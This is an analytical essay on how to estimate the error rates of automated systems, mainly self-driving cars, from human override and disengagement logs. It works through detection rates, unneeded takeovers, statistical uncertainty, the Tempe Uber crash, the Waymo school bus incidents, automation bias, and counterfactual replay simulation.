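If people caught 60% of the errors, the error rate is 1%. If they caught 30%, it is 2%, and if they caught 10%, it is 6%. A lower bound on the share of errors that supervisors catch therefore also gives an upper bound on the error rate. For instance, if d is at least 40%, e is at most 1.5%.

The short version suits driving, where the published figures are per mile and nobody has counted the predictions. If an error means an episode that needed a takeover, then needed takeovers per mile divided by d, the share of errors that drivers catch, gives errors per mile. Waymo's count in the last California reports works out to 52 disengagements per million test miles. As an illustration, if experts judged half of these necessary, the error rate would be about 43 per million miles with drivers catching 60% of errors, and 87 with drivers catching 30%.

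### When a trend in overrides follows errors

A company that cannot tell how large its error rate is might still hope to see whether it is falling. If d and f are the same in two periods, the formula gives

change in r = (d − f) × change in e

The unknown f no longer appears on the left side, and r moves in the same direction as e provided that d is greater than f. However, r can change by a smaller proportion than e. If errors in the example halve, caught errors fall from 600 to 300, but unneeded overrides stay at about 498. The override rate therefore falls by only 27%, to 0.80%. A reader who took that 27% as the drop in errors would greatly underestimate the improvement.

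The log can't show whether d has stayed the same, and a change in d can imitate or hide a change in e:

| What changes | Caught errors | Missed errors | Unneeded overrides | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 600 | 400 | 495 | 1.095% |
| **Errors halve** | 300 | 200 | 498 | 0.80% |
| **d falls to 30%** | 300 | 700 | 495 | 0.80% |
| **Errors double and d falls to 30%** | 600 | 1,400 | 490 | 1.09% |

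The second and third rows would look the same on any chart of overrides, although missed errors fall by half in one and rise by 75% in the other. In the bottom row, the system's error rate has doubled but the override rate has barely changed.

The mix of cases also has to stay the same, because d and f are averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose drivers override 0.1% of correct predictions on freeways and 0.9% downtown, and half of the fleet's predictions are made in each setting. If the downtown share rises to 80%, f rises from 0.5% to 0.74%, and r rises by about a fifth even if the error rate is 1% everywhere. An analyst can avoid this by calculating r separately for each kind of road and correcting it with that road's d and f.

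Correcting override rates with old values of d and f does not make them comparable if those values have changed. In the bottom row of the table, an analyst who used last year's 60% and 0.5% would estimate an error rate of 0.99%, when the true rate is 2%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real data. Google's Gemma 3 answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A third model judged the answers, but it was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers, where d − f was 0.09, than in Qwen's, where it was 0.38. The judge's raw approvals put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single pair of values for d and f put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The correction increased the error because it divides by d − f, which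 magnifies any mismatch when d − f is small. A company comparing two software versions runs the same risk if it measures its drivers' d and f on only one of them.

### Whether supervision changes as the system improves

Zhao and colleagues argue that d and f will not stay constant in autonomous driving. Whether the car or the driver initiates a disengagement, safety depends on a person reacting quickly and correctly. They expect drivers to become less aware of developing danger and more trusting of the car as the software improves, and so to step in less often when they should. They conclude that the disengagement rate "is not a safety indicator" and that treating it as one could be dangerous.

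In the formula, e and d fall together. Suppose errors halve, from 1,000 to 500, while d drops from 60% to 20%. Drivers now catch 100 errors and make about 498 unneeded overrides, so r falls to 0.60%, 45% below where it started. But drivers still miss 400 errors, as many as before, so people sharing the road with the test cars are no safer than they were before the software improved. If d fell any further, they would face more uncaught errors than before the improvement, while the published rate kept falling.

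This supports the argument as it applies to supervised driving, but r was not misleading about the software, which did make half as many errors. The software's error rate matters for a car that will later drive with nobody on board, because no driver will be there to correct its errors. When the system is getting better, declining attention alone does not make r and e move in opposite directions.

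The greater danger is a bad update after a long period of good performance. Zhao and colleagues note that a downward trend does not mean that every update is an improvement, and that a forecast based on the trend will not reflect a bad one until failures start to come in. Overrides also give a weaker warning once drivers have learned to rely on the system. If an update doubles the errors from 500 back to 1,000, the drivers who now catch 20% of errors will miss 800 instead of 400, but overrides will rise by only 16%, from about 598 to 695. If drivers still caught 60% of errors, the same update would raise overrides by 37%.

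Growing trust should also lower f, and the formula provides stronger support for the paper's argument here than the paper itself does. If f in the original example fell from 0.5% to 0.25% and nothing else changed, r would drop by 23%, almost as much as if errors had halved. The problem grows as the system gets better. Unneeded overrides make up 45% of the total when 1% of predictions are wrong, but 89% when 0.1% are. For a very good system, r is close to f and mostly measures how cautious the supervisors are. A company under pressure to show a low rate could tell its drivers to override less, which would lower both f and d. Zhao and colleagues worry about this incentive.

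Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) interpret the same kind of data with more confidence. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, they model the disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported in California from December 2017 to November 2019. They treat the rate as a proxy for reliability and a falling rate as a sign of better technology. Their model adjusts for how far each car drove in each month, which improves on yearly totals, but it has no term for changes in the drivers. A falling rate shows better technology only if d and f stayed roughly constant over those two years, and the reports contain no data that could show whether they did.

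A large enough fall in r is still some evidence that the error rate fell, because we can work out how far d or f would have had to move to produce it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the lowest rate from any company in California fell by 61%, from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. If every reported disengagement was a caught error, and the cars made as many errors as before, a d of 60% would have had to drop to 23%, which is a large change in three years. But the same work notes that some manufacturers leave out manual disengagements they consider unnecessary. In the example, a company that began doing this would immediately cut its reported rate by 45%. In the year of the change, this would look like a large improvement in the cars. After that, the trend would be easier to interpret than before, because the reported rate would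 equal e × d.

Zhao and colleagues do not estimate how much supervision declines, so they show that trends can mislead but not how often. Their conclusion is right for a raw disengagement rate, but too strong for a rate reported with measurements of d and f for each software version. They themselves accept that better monitoring and log analysis might make the data usable.

### Chance, drivers and places

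Even with d and f fixed, the number of overrides varies by chance from one period to the next. If overrides are independent, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, or 33 for a count of 1,095. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,030 to 1,160 overrides, or 1.03% to 1.16% of predictions. The interval for the error rate, 0.89% to 1.11%, is wider relative to the estimate because the subtraction removes almost half of r but none of the uncertainty. With 10,000 predictions instead of 100,000, it would run from about 0.7% to 1.3%. A company most needs the estimate in the days just after a software update, when it has even less data.

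These intervals leave out any uncertainty in d and f. Suppose the company estimated d from 30 known errors, 18 of which drivers had caught. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) used simulations to compare ways of calculating intervals for estimates like this. The Wald interval, the usual textbook method, was among the least accurate. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly toward one half, did better. For 18 out of 30, the Wilson interval is 42% to 75%, so e could be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.4%, even before accounting for chance variation in the override count.

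Small samples are a bigger problem for rare events like unneeded overrides. If reviewers found one override among 200 correct predictions, the Wald interval for f would extend below zero. The Wilson interval would run from 0.1% to 2.8%, with an upper end more than twice the overall override rate.

Overrides also tend to cluster. A nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one on the same route, and a badly marked construction site can cause a takeover every time a car passes. An analyst learns much less about the software from twenty takeovers at one site than from twenty in different places. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a sliding scale for grouped test questions. If the results within a group are unrelated, each one counts in full, and if they always agree, the whole group counts as one observation.

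The usual way to place data on this scale is the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the cases in a cluster are. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Suppose 50 drivers each supervised 2,000 of the 100,000 predictions, and ρ is 0.001. The design effect is about 3, and the interval for r becomes 1.7 times as wide, from 0.98% to 1.21%. This value of ρ would arise if drivers' override rates typically differed from the average by about a third of a percentage point, which is not an extreme assumption.

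Driving more miles with the same 50 people would narrow the margin on r very little. Ten times as many predictions would reduce it only from 0.11 to 0.09 percentage points, because the sample would still include just 50 drivers. Hiring or rotating in more drivers would narrow it more. Anglin found that an accurate interval for clustered data has to account for the small number of clusters as well as the reduced effective sample size.

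Resampling can combine all these sources of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses it for comments on 82 scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program draws 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the raw rate from all the pairs of comments on them. It also draws new values for the counterparts of d and f, to reflect the limited data behind them, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the corrected rates form the interval. For overrides, the program would draw drivers or locations instead of papers, keeping all the data from each one together.

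Published disengagement data allow only part of this, since they identify the car but not the driver. Hong and colleagues tested whether some cars had more disengagements than others after adjusting for mileage, and found little sign of it at any of the four companies. But Cruise had 154 disengagements across 304 cars, about one for every two cars, so the test had little data for comparing them. Pony AI had 43 disengagements in total, and all of those in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven few miles. The uncertainty band around its estimated rate was very wide because the early part of the curve depended on those two cars.

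## Errors that nobody overrides

Once experts have reviewed the overrides, most of the remaining uncertainty about the error rate comes from the detection rate d. A person can override an error only if it changes something they can see, they are looking, they have enough information to recognize the mistake, they doubt the system enough to act, and they can intervene in time. If each of these five conditions holds for 90% of the errors that met the earlier ones, people override only about 59% of errors (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

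The override log has no entries for the other 41%. Analysts have to learn about them from crash investigations, experiments and other people's records.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental self-driving system, with an operator behind the wheel, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software registered as the car approached her.

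| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle | None |
| **5.2** | Unknown object | Stationary |
| **4.2** | Vehicle | Stationary |
| **3.9** | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| **2.6** | Bicycle | Stationary |
| **2.5** | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
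| **1.5** | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it did not use her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road.

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software always predicted that the woman crossing the road would be outside the car's path, so its errors didn't make the car brake or swerve. The car stayed in its lane at about 44 mph. An attentive operator would have seen her crossing and the car not slowing, but not that the software was misclassifying her, because the dashboard tablet showed only the route and the car's movement. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not over a misclassification. If the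 woman had stopped in the next lane to let the car pass, the software could have made most of the same errors, and nobody would have had a reason to override it.

Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases, because the company worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her until it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

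According to phone records, the operator was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The car covered more than 300 feet in between. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Investigators found from the cabin video that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. An error that lasted only an instant had about a one in three chance of happening while her eyes were off the road. For such errors, d could hardly have been above 66%, even if she had caught every one that happened while she was watching the road.

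The system disengaged twice on this trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, it sounded an alert that it was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later, logged the event on the tablet and soon switched the system back on. The second disengagement came when she steered just before impact. An analyst who simply counted disengagements would credit her with responding promptly to the alert and overriding the fatal error. Analysts should instead count an error as caught only if the override came early enough to change the outcome. The first takeover is also weak evidence that she was watching the road, because she only had to hear the alert to respond.

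The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The website Visual Expert describes the emphasis on the operator as surprising, since investigators accept that people are bad at passively supervising a reliable machine. This is a fair objection to how blame was assigned, but estimating d mainly requires knowing how common such inattention was. Uber could have measured that without waiting for an error, by counting how often its operators looked away in randomly chosen minutes of cabin video. It had the recordings, but the NTSB found that it rarely used them to check on operators.

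Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. The car's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations.

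### When errors become rare

The operator had completed the same test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People who watch a system through thousands of uneventful trips may become worse at catching its errors, because people tend to miss what they rarely see.

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested the effect of target frequency in simulated baggage screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people searched mock X-ray images for less time and missed more targets when targets were rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that reducing targets from 50% of the images to 1% in an artificial baggage task quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. It adds that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this effect.

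The effect seems to get much worse at very low rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Detection depended on how rare each kind of item was. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

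If people supervising automated cars behave the same way, their detection rate will fall as the system improves, and overrides will fall faster than errors. Drivers might also catch most familiar mistakes, such as braking for shadows, and miss most unusual ones. A single value of d would then mostly reflect the familiar mistakes and be far too high for the kinds of error the company knows least about.

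The two main explanations for the rarity effect are that people become worse at telling targets from everything else, or that they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. The smaller studies tended to find the largest shifts, possibly because studies with weaker results went unpublished, so the true shift could be smaller.

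A simple model shows how reluctance alone can lower d. Suppose a driver's alarm varies from moment to moment along a normal distribution, and its average is 2.5 standard deviations higher when the car is making a mistake. A driver who takes over whenever alarm is more than 1.5 standard deviations above its usual level will catch 84% of errors (d) and override 6.7% of correct predictions (f). If the driver waits until alarm is 2.5 standard deviations above the usual level, d falls to 50% and f to 0.6%. Overrides fall steeply even though neither the software nor the driver's ability to recognize errors has changed.

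Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose boredom as another reason people miss rare targets. They analyzed data from 60 people who each searched about 1,400 displays for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for much of the effect of rarity on misses. Statistical models without a direct effect of rarity fitted best, but often only by a small margin, so the researchers concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect too.

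How to keep d high depends on why drivers fail to override. If they are too reluctant to act, a company could tell them to take over sooner, but this would also lead to more unneeded overrides. That instruction won't help a driver who is daydreaming. A camera that tracks eye movements would have caught the Tempe operator looking at her phone, but it could miss a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

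Attempts to help people notice rare targets have mostly failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments that tested remedies such as forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and they also caused more false alarms. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and started monitoring operators' attention in real time. The laboratory results suggest that two people may not notice many more rare errors than one, though the NTSB also noted that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do.

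### Whether this happens to drivers

Nobody seems to have shown the rarity effect in people supervising automated cars. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and Wolfe in which people looking for road hazards became more reluctant to report rare ones only when they received feedback on their answers. That task is closer to driving than searching a suitcase is, but the participants were looking for hazards rather than for mistakes by a car that was driving them.

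Supervising drivers get some feedback, but it is hard to tell how much. When they leave the car alone and nothing bad happens, they learn that it didn't need help. If this works like feedback in the laboratory, we should expect test drivers to become more reluctant to intervene as errors become rarer. But drivers who take over as a precaution don't find out whether the car would have avoided an accident without them. Drivers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare even if they get no feedback, as people did with rare targets in Dewis and colleagues' experiment, which gave them none.

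Driving also differs from baggage screening because the hazards move. A screener can look at an image until satisfied, but a driver may have only a second or two to notice a mistake. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that older vigilance research, which used brief signals, also suggests that people are more likely to miss signals when they are rare. This is some reason to expect the same effect in drivers.

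The errors in a good self-driving system are also far rarer than the targets in most experiments. Most of the low-rate conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected had targets in 2% to 5% of trials. Waymo's last California figures average one disengagement per 19,234 test miles. If a driver covers 100 miles per shift, that is about 190 shifts between disengagements on average. We can't determine d under those conditions from the laboratory results, but the results make it risky to assume that a value measured when errors were common still holds.

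### Accepting a wrong suggestion

People also miss errors that are common and right in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

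| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read, that would explain part of the drop in accuracy, but probably not a fall of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists.

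A radiologist who gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion must have overridden it, so the right-hand column gives a minimum for d. A radiologist who gave the wrong rating despite a correct suggestion overrode it unnecessarily, so f was about 20% for the inexperienced group. That group correctly overrode 19.8% of wrong suggestions, which is about the same rate. They may also have replaced some wrong suggestions with a different wrong category, which would make d higher. Unless they did this often, the number of overrides would barely depend on how many suggestions were wrong.

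A driver who trusts the car too much may stop checking it, and so miss its errors rather than accept them. The radiologists saw each suggestion and could adopt it as their own answer, whereas a driver usually sees only how the car moves. A remote agent who answers a car's question is more like the radiologists, particularly if the question includes the car's own guess.

The number of overrides also depends on how people choose to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's AI agent, which carries out coding tasks by taking actions such as running code. It asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more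 often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. An analyst who counted only interruptions could therefore see the rate nearly double even if the agent made just as many mistakes. Many interruptions also weren't corrections. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and the 32% in which users corrected the agent or added missing technical context weren't all corrections either. These figures compare people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic also used its own AI model to classify the reasons for interruptions.

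### The school bus in Austin

In the Austin school bus case, a Waymo car requested help and a person gave it the wrong answer, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

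Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its question to the remote agent, and another car passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus, one of them Waymo's.

The car's software was right to be uncertain, but the agent's wrong answer removed that uncertainty. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information, whether the agent held a US driver's license, and why the car followed unsafe advice. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed. The software can reject an agent's suggestion, but it had requested this one because it was uncertain, so it may have had little basis for rejecting it.

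Waymo's log would presumably contain one remote-assistance session and no override for the illegal pass, because nobody tried to stop the car. An analyst who used the agent's answer as the reference label would record the pass as correct.

The missing label came from the school district, whose buses have cameras that record vehicles passing while the stop arms are out, whether or not anyone in or behind those vehicles notices the mistake. The district had reported several such passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year and reported another on January 14.

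Federal regulators first learned of the problem from a news report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on September 22, 2025, in which a Waymo car with no safety operator stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing near children who were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on October 17 and judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. In December, a month before the Austin car passed the bus, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

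Waymo's cars may have been breaking the law around school buses for a long time without anyone outside the company knowing. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing a violation. A city with no reports may therefore just have no cameras on its buses. Koopman also asks whether Waymo knew about the behavior before it became public and, if the behavior was new, how it got through testing.

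The bus cameras count errors independently of overrides, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and waited correctly. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke the school bus law perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. A firmer comparison would need the number of encounters for both groups. Waymo could probably find its own number by searching its cars' recordings for stopped school buses.

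## Overrides of predictions that were right

People also take over from cars that were about to do the right thing. When a system makes few errors, these unneeded overrides can greatly outnumber the ones that catch errors, and it is often hard to tell the two apart from the log. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) reproduces an Uber entry from March 2018 that gives the cause as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", which could describe almost any takeover in which nothing had broken.

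### Reasons for taking over

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| **Precaution** | A pedestrian might step off the curb, so the driver brakes |
| **Discomfort** | The car follows a truck at a safe distance that feels too close |
| **Preference** | The owner wants to drive faster or take another street |
| **Company instructions** | Drivers have orders to take over at every railroad crossing |
| **Planned test** | An engineer switches the system off to see how the handover works |
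| **Misjudgement** | The driver thinks another car is about to hit theirs, and it isn't |

In privately owned cars, most takeovers happen because the driver intends to do something different from what the system is doing. Wang and Zhou excluded 4,192 takeovers at turns, 2,581 at lane changes and 3,090 at stops for traffic lights, stop signs and similar controls, which together made up 60% of their full collection. When a driver brakes for a red light that the system was never built to handle, the takeover reflects a design limit rather than a wrong prediction.

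Even this sorting was uncertain. When members of the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. The reviewers only had to identify the type of maneuver. Deciding whether a takeover was necessary is harder, so reviewers would probably disagree about it more.

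Discomfort and misjudgement partly come from how people see moving objects. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models drivers with three limitations. They estimate distance less precisely when objects are farther away, they react almost by reflex to rapidly approaching objects as urgent threats, and they act after a delay. The model covers the first seconds after a takeover, but the same limitations probably affect the decision to take over. A driver who thinks a gap is closing faster than it is will take over even if the car was going to brake in time.

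A new company instruction to drivers can immediately change the override rate. Suppose a company tells its drivers to take over at every railroad crossing, and its cars reach 500 crossings a month. The drivers will log 500 more overrides a month, even if the software would have handled every crossing correctly. An analyst can easily exclude these overrides if the drivers record the instruction as the reason, but not if they record only "operator discretion".

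Vague entries also affect research on the causes of disengagements. Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the disengagements they analyzed to errors in the automated system. They excluded all of Apple's and Uber's records because the descriptions were repetitive. If many of Uber's takeovers were precautionary, excluding them raised the share attributed to the system. Excluding Apple's records may have lowered that share, because some of them describe clear faults, such as "Motion planning timed out". The 75% figure also depends on the companies' own descriptions of what went wrong.

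### Why a good takeover can be a bad label

A safety driver should often take over when the car is probably right. Suppose an unneeded takeover costs 1 unit, in lost test time and a small risk of confusing other drivers, and failing to take over from a real error costs 1,000. If p is the chance that the car is making an error, taking over is worthwhile when

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 1

which means whenever p is above about 0.1%. If a driver follows this rule and takes over in 50 situations where the chance of an error averages 2%, about one of the takeovers will turn out to have been needed. All 50 were good decisions. But an analyst who labelled every takeover as an error would be wrong 49 times.

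Taking over can also cause a crash. In October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 mph on El Camino Real in Mountain View when a car in the lane to its left began moving over to get around a box truck. Waymo (2018) reported that the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist who had been riding behind at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to pass. The motorcycle collided with the Waymo's right rear corner, and the motorcyclist reported injuries.

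Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a simulation in which the software avoided a collision by slowing the car and moving it slightly within its lane. If the simulation is right, the human driver caused the crash by overriding a correct prediction. TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* objected that Waymo had released no data about the incident. The objection is fair, since Waymo had an interest in the result. The claim is still plausible, because the motorcyclist had already left the Waymo's lane and the simulated car only had to stay in it. It's less certain what the driver on the left would have done.

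### Choosing the extreme cases

Wang and Zhou also looked for dangerous takeovers. They screened 5,781 that happened at more than 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and labelled 749 by hand. A takeover qualified for review if it met any of nine indicators, which included hard braking, fast steering, straying more than 0.85 metres from the middle of the lane, and a *time to collision* (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) below two seconds.

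| Label | Cases | Share of the 749 |
|---|---|---|
| **Closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead** | 323 | 43.1% |
| **Vehicle ahead missing, late or inconsistent in the log** (part of the 323) | 97 | 13.0% |
| **Sharp curve** | 122 | 16.3% |
| **Large or very close vehicle nearby** | 107 | 14.3% |
| **Another vehicle cutting in** | 82 | 10.9% |
| **Lanes merging, splitting or changing** | 69 | 9.2% |
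| **Lane lines hard to see** | 58 | 7.7% |
| **Oncoming traffic** | 29 | 3.9% |
| **Car swaying in its lane** | 20 | 2.7% |
| **Warning sign or similar** | 16 | 2.1% |
| **Bump or other road disturbance** | 14 | 1.9% |
| **Other** | 30 | 4.0% |

A case could have several labels, which describe the scene but don't establish whether the takeover was necessary. The 97 cases in which the log didn't match the video about the vehicle ahead are the closest to evidence of an error. But about two-thirds of the takeovers in the full dataset were from factory-installed systems, and the researchers couldn't see which vehicle those systems were tracking. So in some of the 97 cases, the log may have been wrong and the system right.

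These 749 cases can't be used to estimate what share of all takeovers were necessary, because four of the nine indicators selected roughly the most extreme 2% of takeovers on some measure, such as how fast the driver turned the steering wheel. These four indicators would have selected about as many cases even if no driver in the dataset had ever taken over because of an error.

The indicators also depend heavily on what the driver did. Eight of them use only the seconds after the takeover, and the ninth uses three seconds on either side of it. A driver who slams on the brakes because of a shadow meets the hard-braking threshold, even though the takeover wasn't needed. If a driver notices early that the car has misjudged a cyclist and slows down gently, that necessary takeover may meet none of the nine.

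If reviewers had judged 375 of the 749 takeovers necessary, the necessary share of all 5,781 could have been anywhere from 6% to 94%, because nobody labelled the other 5,032. Wang and Zhou warn that the reviewed cases don't show how common such situations are in assisted driving.

### The outcome that nobody observes

Labelling all 5,781 takeovers would still not have shown which ones were needed. Suppose a car approaches a cyclist, the driver brakes, and the cyclist rides on unharmed. The video looks the same whether the car would have braked half a second later or not at all, because the driver took over before anyone could see what it would do. Similarly, when a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, no one can see what the defendant would have done if released. In driving, the takeover also changes what everyone nearby does next.

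Danger that keeps growing after a takeover doesn't prove that the driver needed to step in. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, time to collision reached a lower point in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. We would see the same pattern if the system had been about to brake just as hard and the driver braked first. Wang and Zhou say they can't tell from their data how the situation would have developed with the assistance still on.

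### How counterfactual replay works

Counterfactual replay tries to fill in the missing outcome with a simulation. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo does it.

The simulation starts from the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with its sensor recordings. Because everything up to that point really happened, a replay is more realistic than an invented scenario. But after that point, the sensors recorded the road only from where the driver took the car. If the driver stopped behind a parked van but the simulated car keeps going, its sensors should soon have a view past the van. The recording doesn't include that view, so the simulation has to approximate it or run without it.

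Waymo's software then drives the simulated car. For its 2020 results, Waymo used the version that was running in the car during each disengagement. A newer version might have done better, but engineers had improved it using these same disengagements, so its results could have been misleading. The drawback is that the results mainly apply to the software of 2019.

The hardest part is deciding what other road users would have done. Waymo first assumes that they move as they did in the recording, and checks whether the simulated car overlaps with any of them. An overlap may be unrealistic. For example, another car might be following the Waymo in the hypothetical case where the operator resumes speed because a pedestrian isn't going to cross. In the replay, the Waymo keeps slowing down and the recorded car hits it from behind, because in reality that car's driver had no reason to slow.

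When there is an overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded movement with the output of a behavior model, which calculates when a person would respond and how hard they would brake or swerve. Waymo calibrated its models on real collisions and near-collisions, and uses different ones for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Some simulations skip this step. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), for example, keeps the other vehicle on a predetermined path. This is simpler, but it will produce crashes that an ordinary driver would have avoided.

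Small assumptions about how people behave can change the simulated result. Suppose the simulated car and the car behind it are both traveling at 30 mph, 15 metres apart, and the simulated car brakes to a stop. If the follower brakes equally hard, they collide only if the follower takes longer than about 1.1 seconds to respond. Raising the assumed response time from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds therefore changes the result from no contact to a crash.

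Waymo's published results use models that produce a single response to each situation. If one driver in five would respond too slowly in this example, 100 such takeovers should count as about 20 contacts, but a model with a fixed response time of 1.0 seconds produces none. Schwall and colleagues suggest that assigning probabilities to different outcomes could be a better but more complex approach.

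Waymo applies the behavior models only when the recorded paths overlap, so the models can remove a contact from the count but can't add one. Suppose an operator brakes, and an approaching driver sees this and brakes too. If the Waymo car had kept going, the other driver might have kept going as well and hit it. In the replay, the other car still brakes as recorded, so the paths don't overlap and Waymo doesn't model what the other driver would otherwise have done. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge more generally that some events without a simulated contact could have ended in a real one, for instance if the other driver had been distracted.

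Testing can also be circular. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) notes that researchers use the same well-known model of how drivers follow the car ahead both to predict what human drivers will do and to simulate their responses. If a company used the model for both purposes in one test, the simulated drivers would behave just as its software predicted, but real drivers might not. The paper recommends checking such models against real-world data first.

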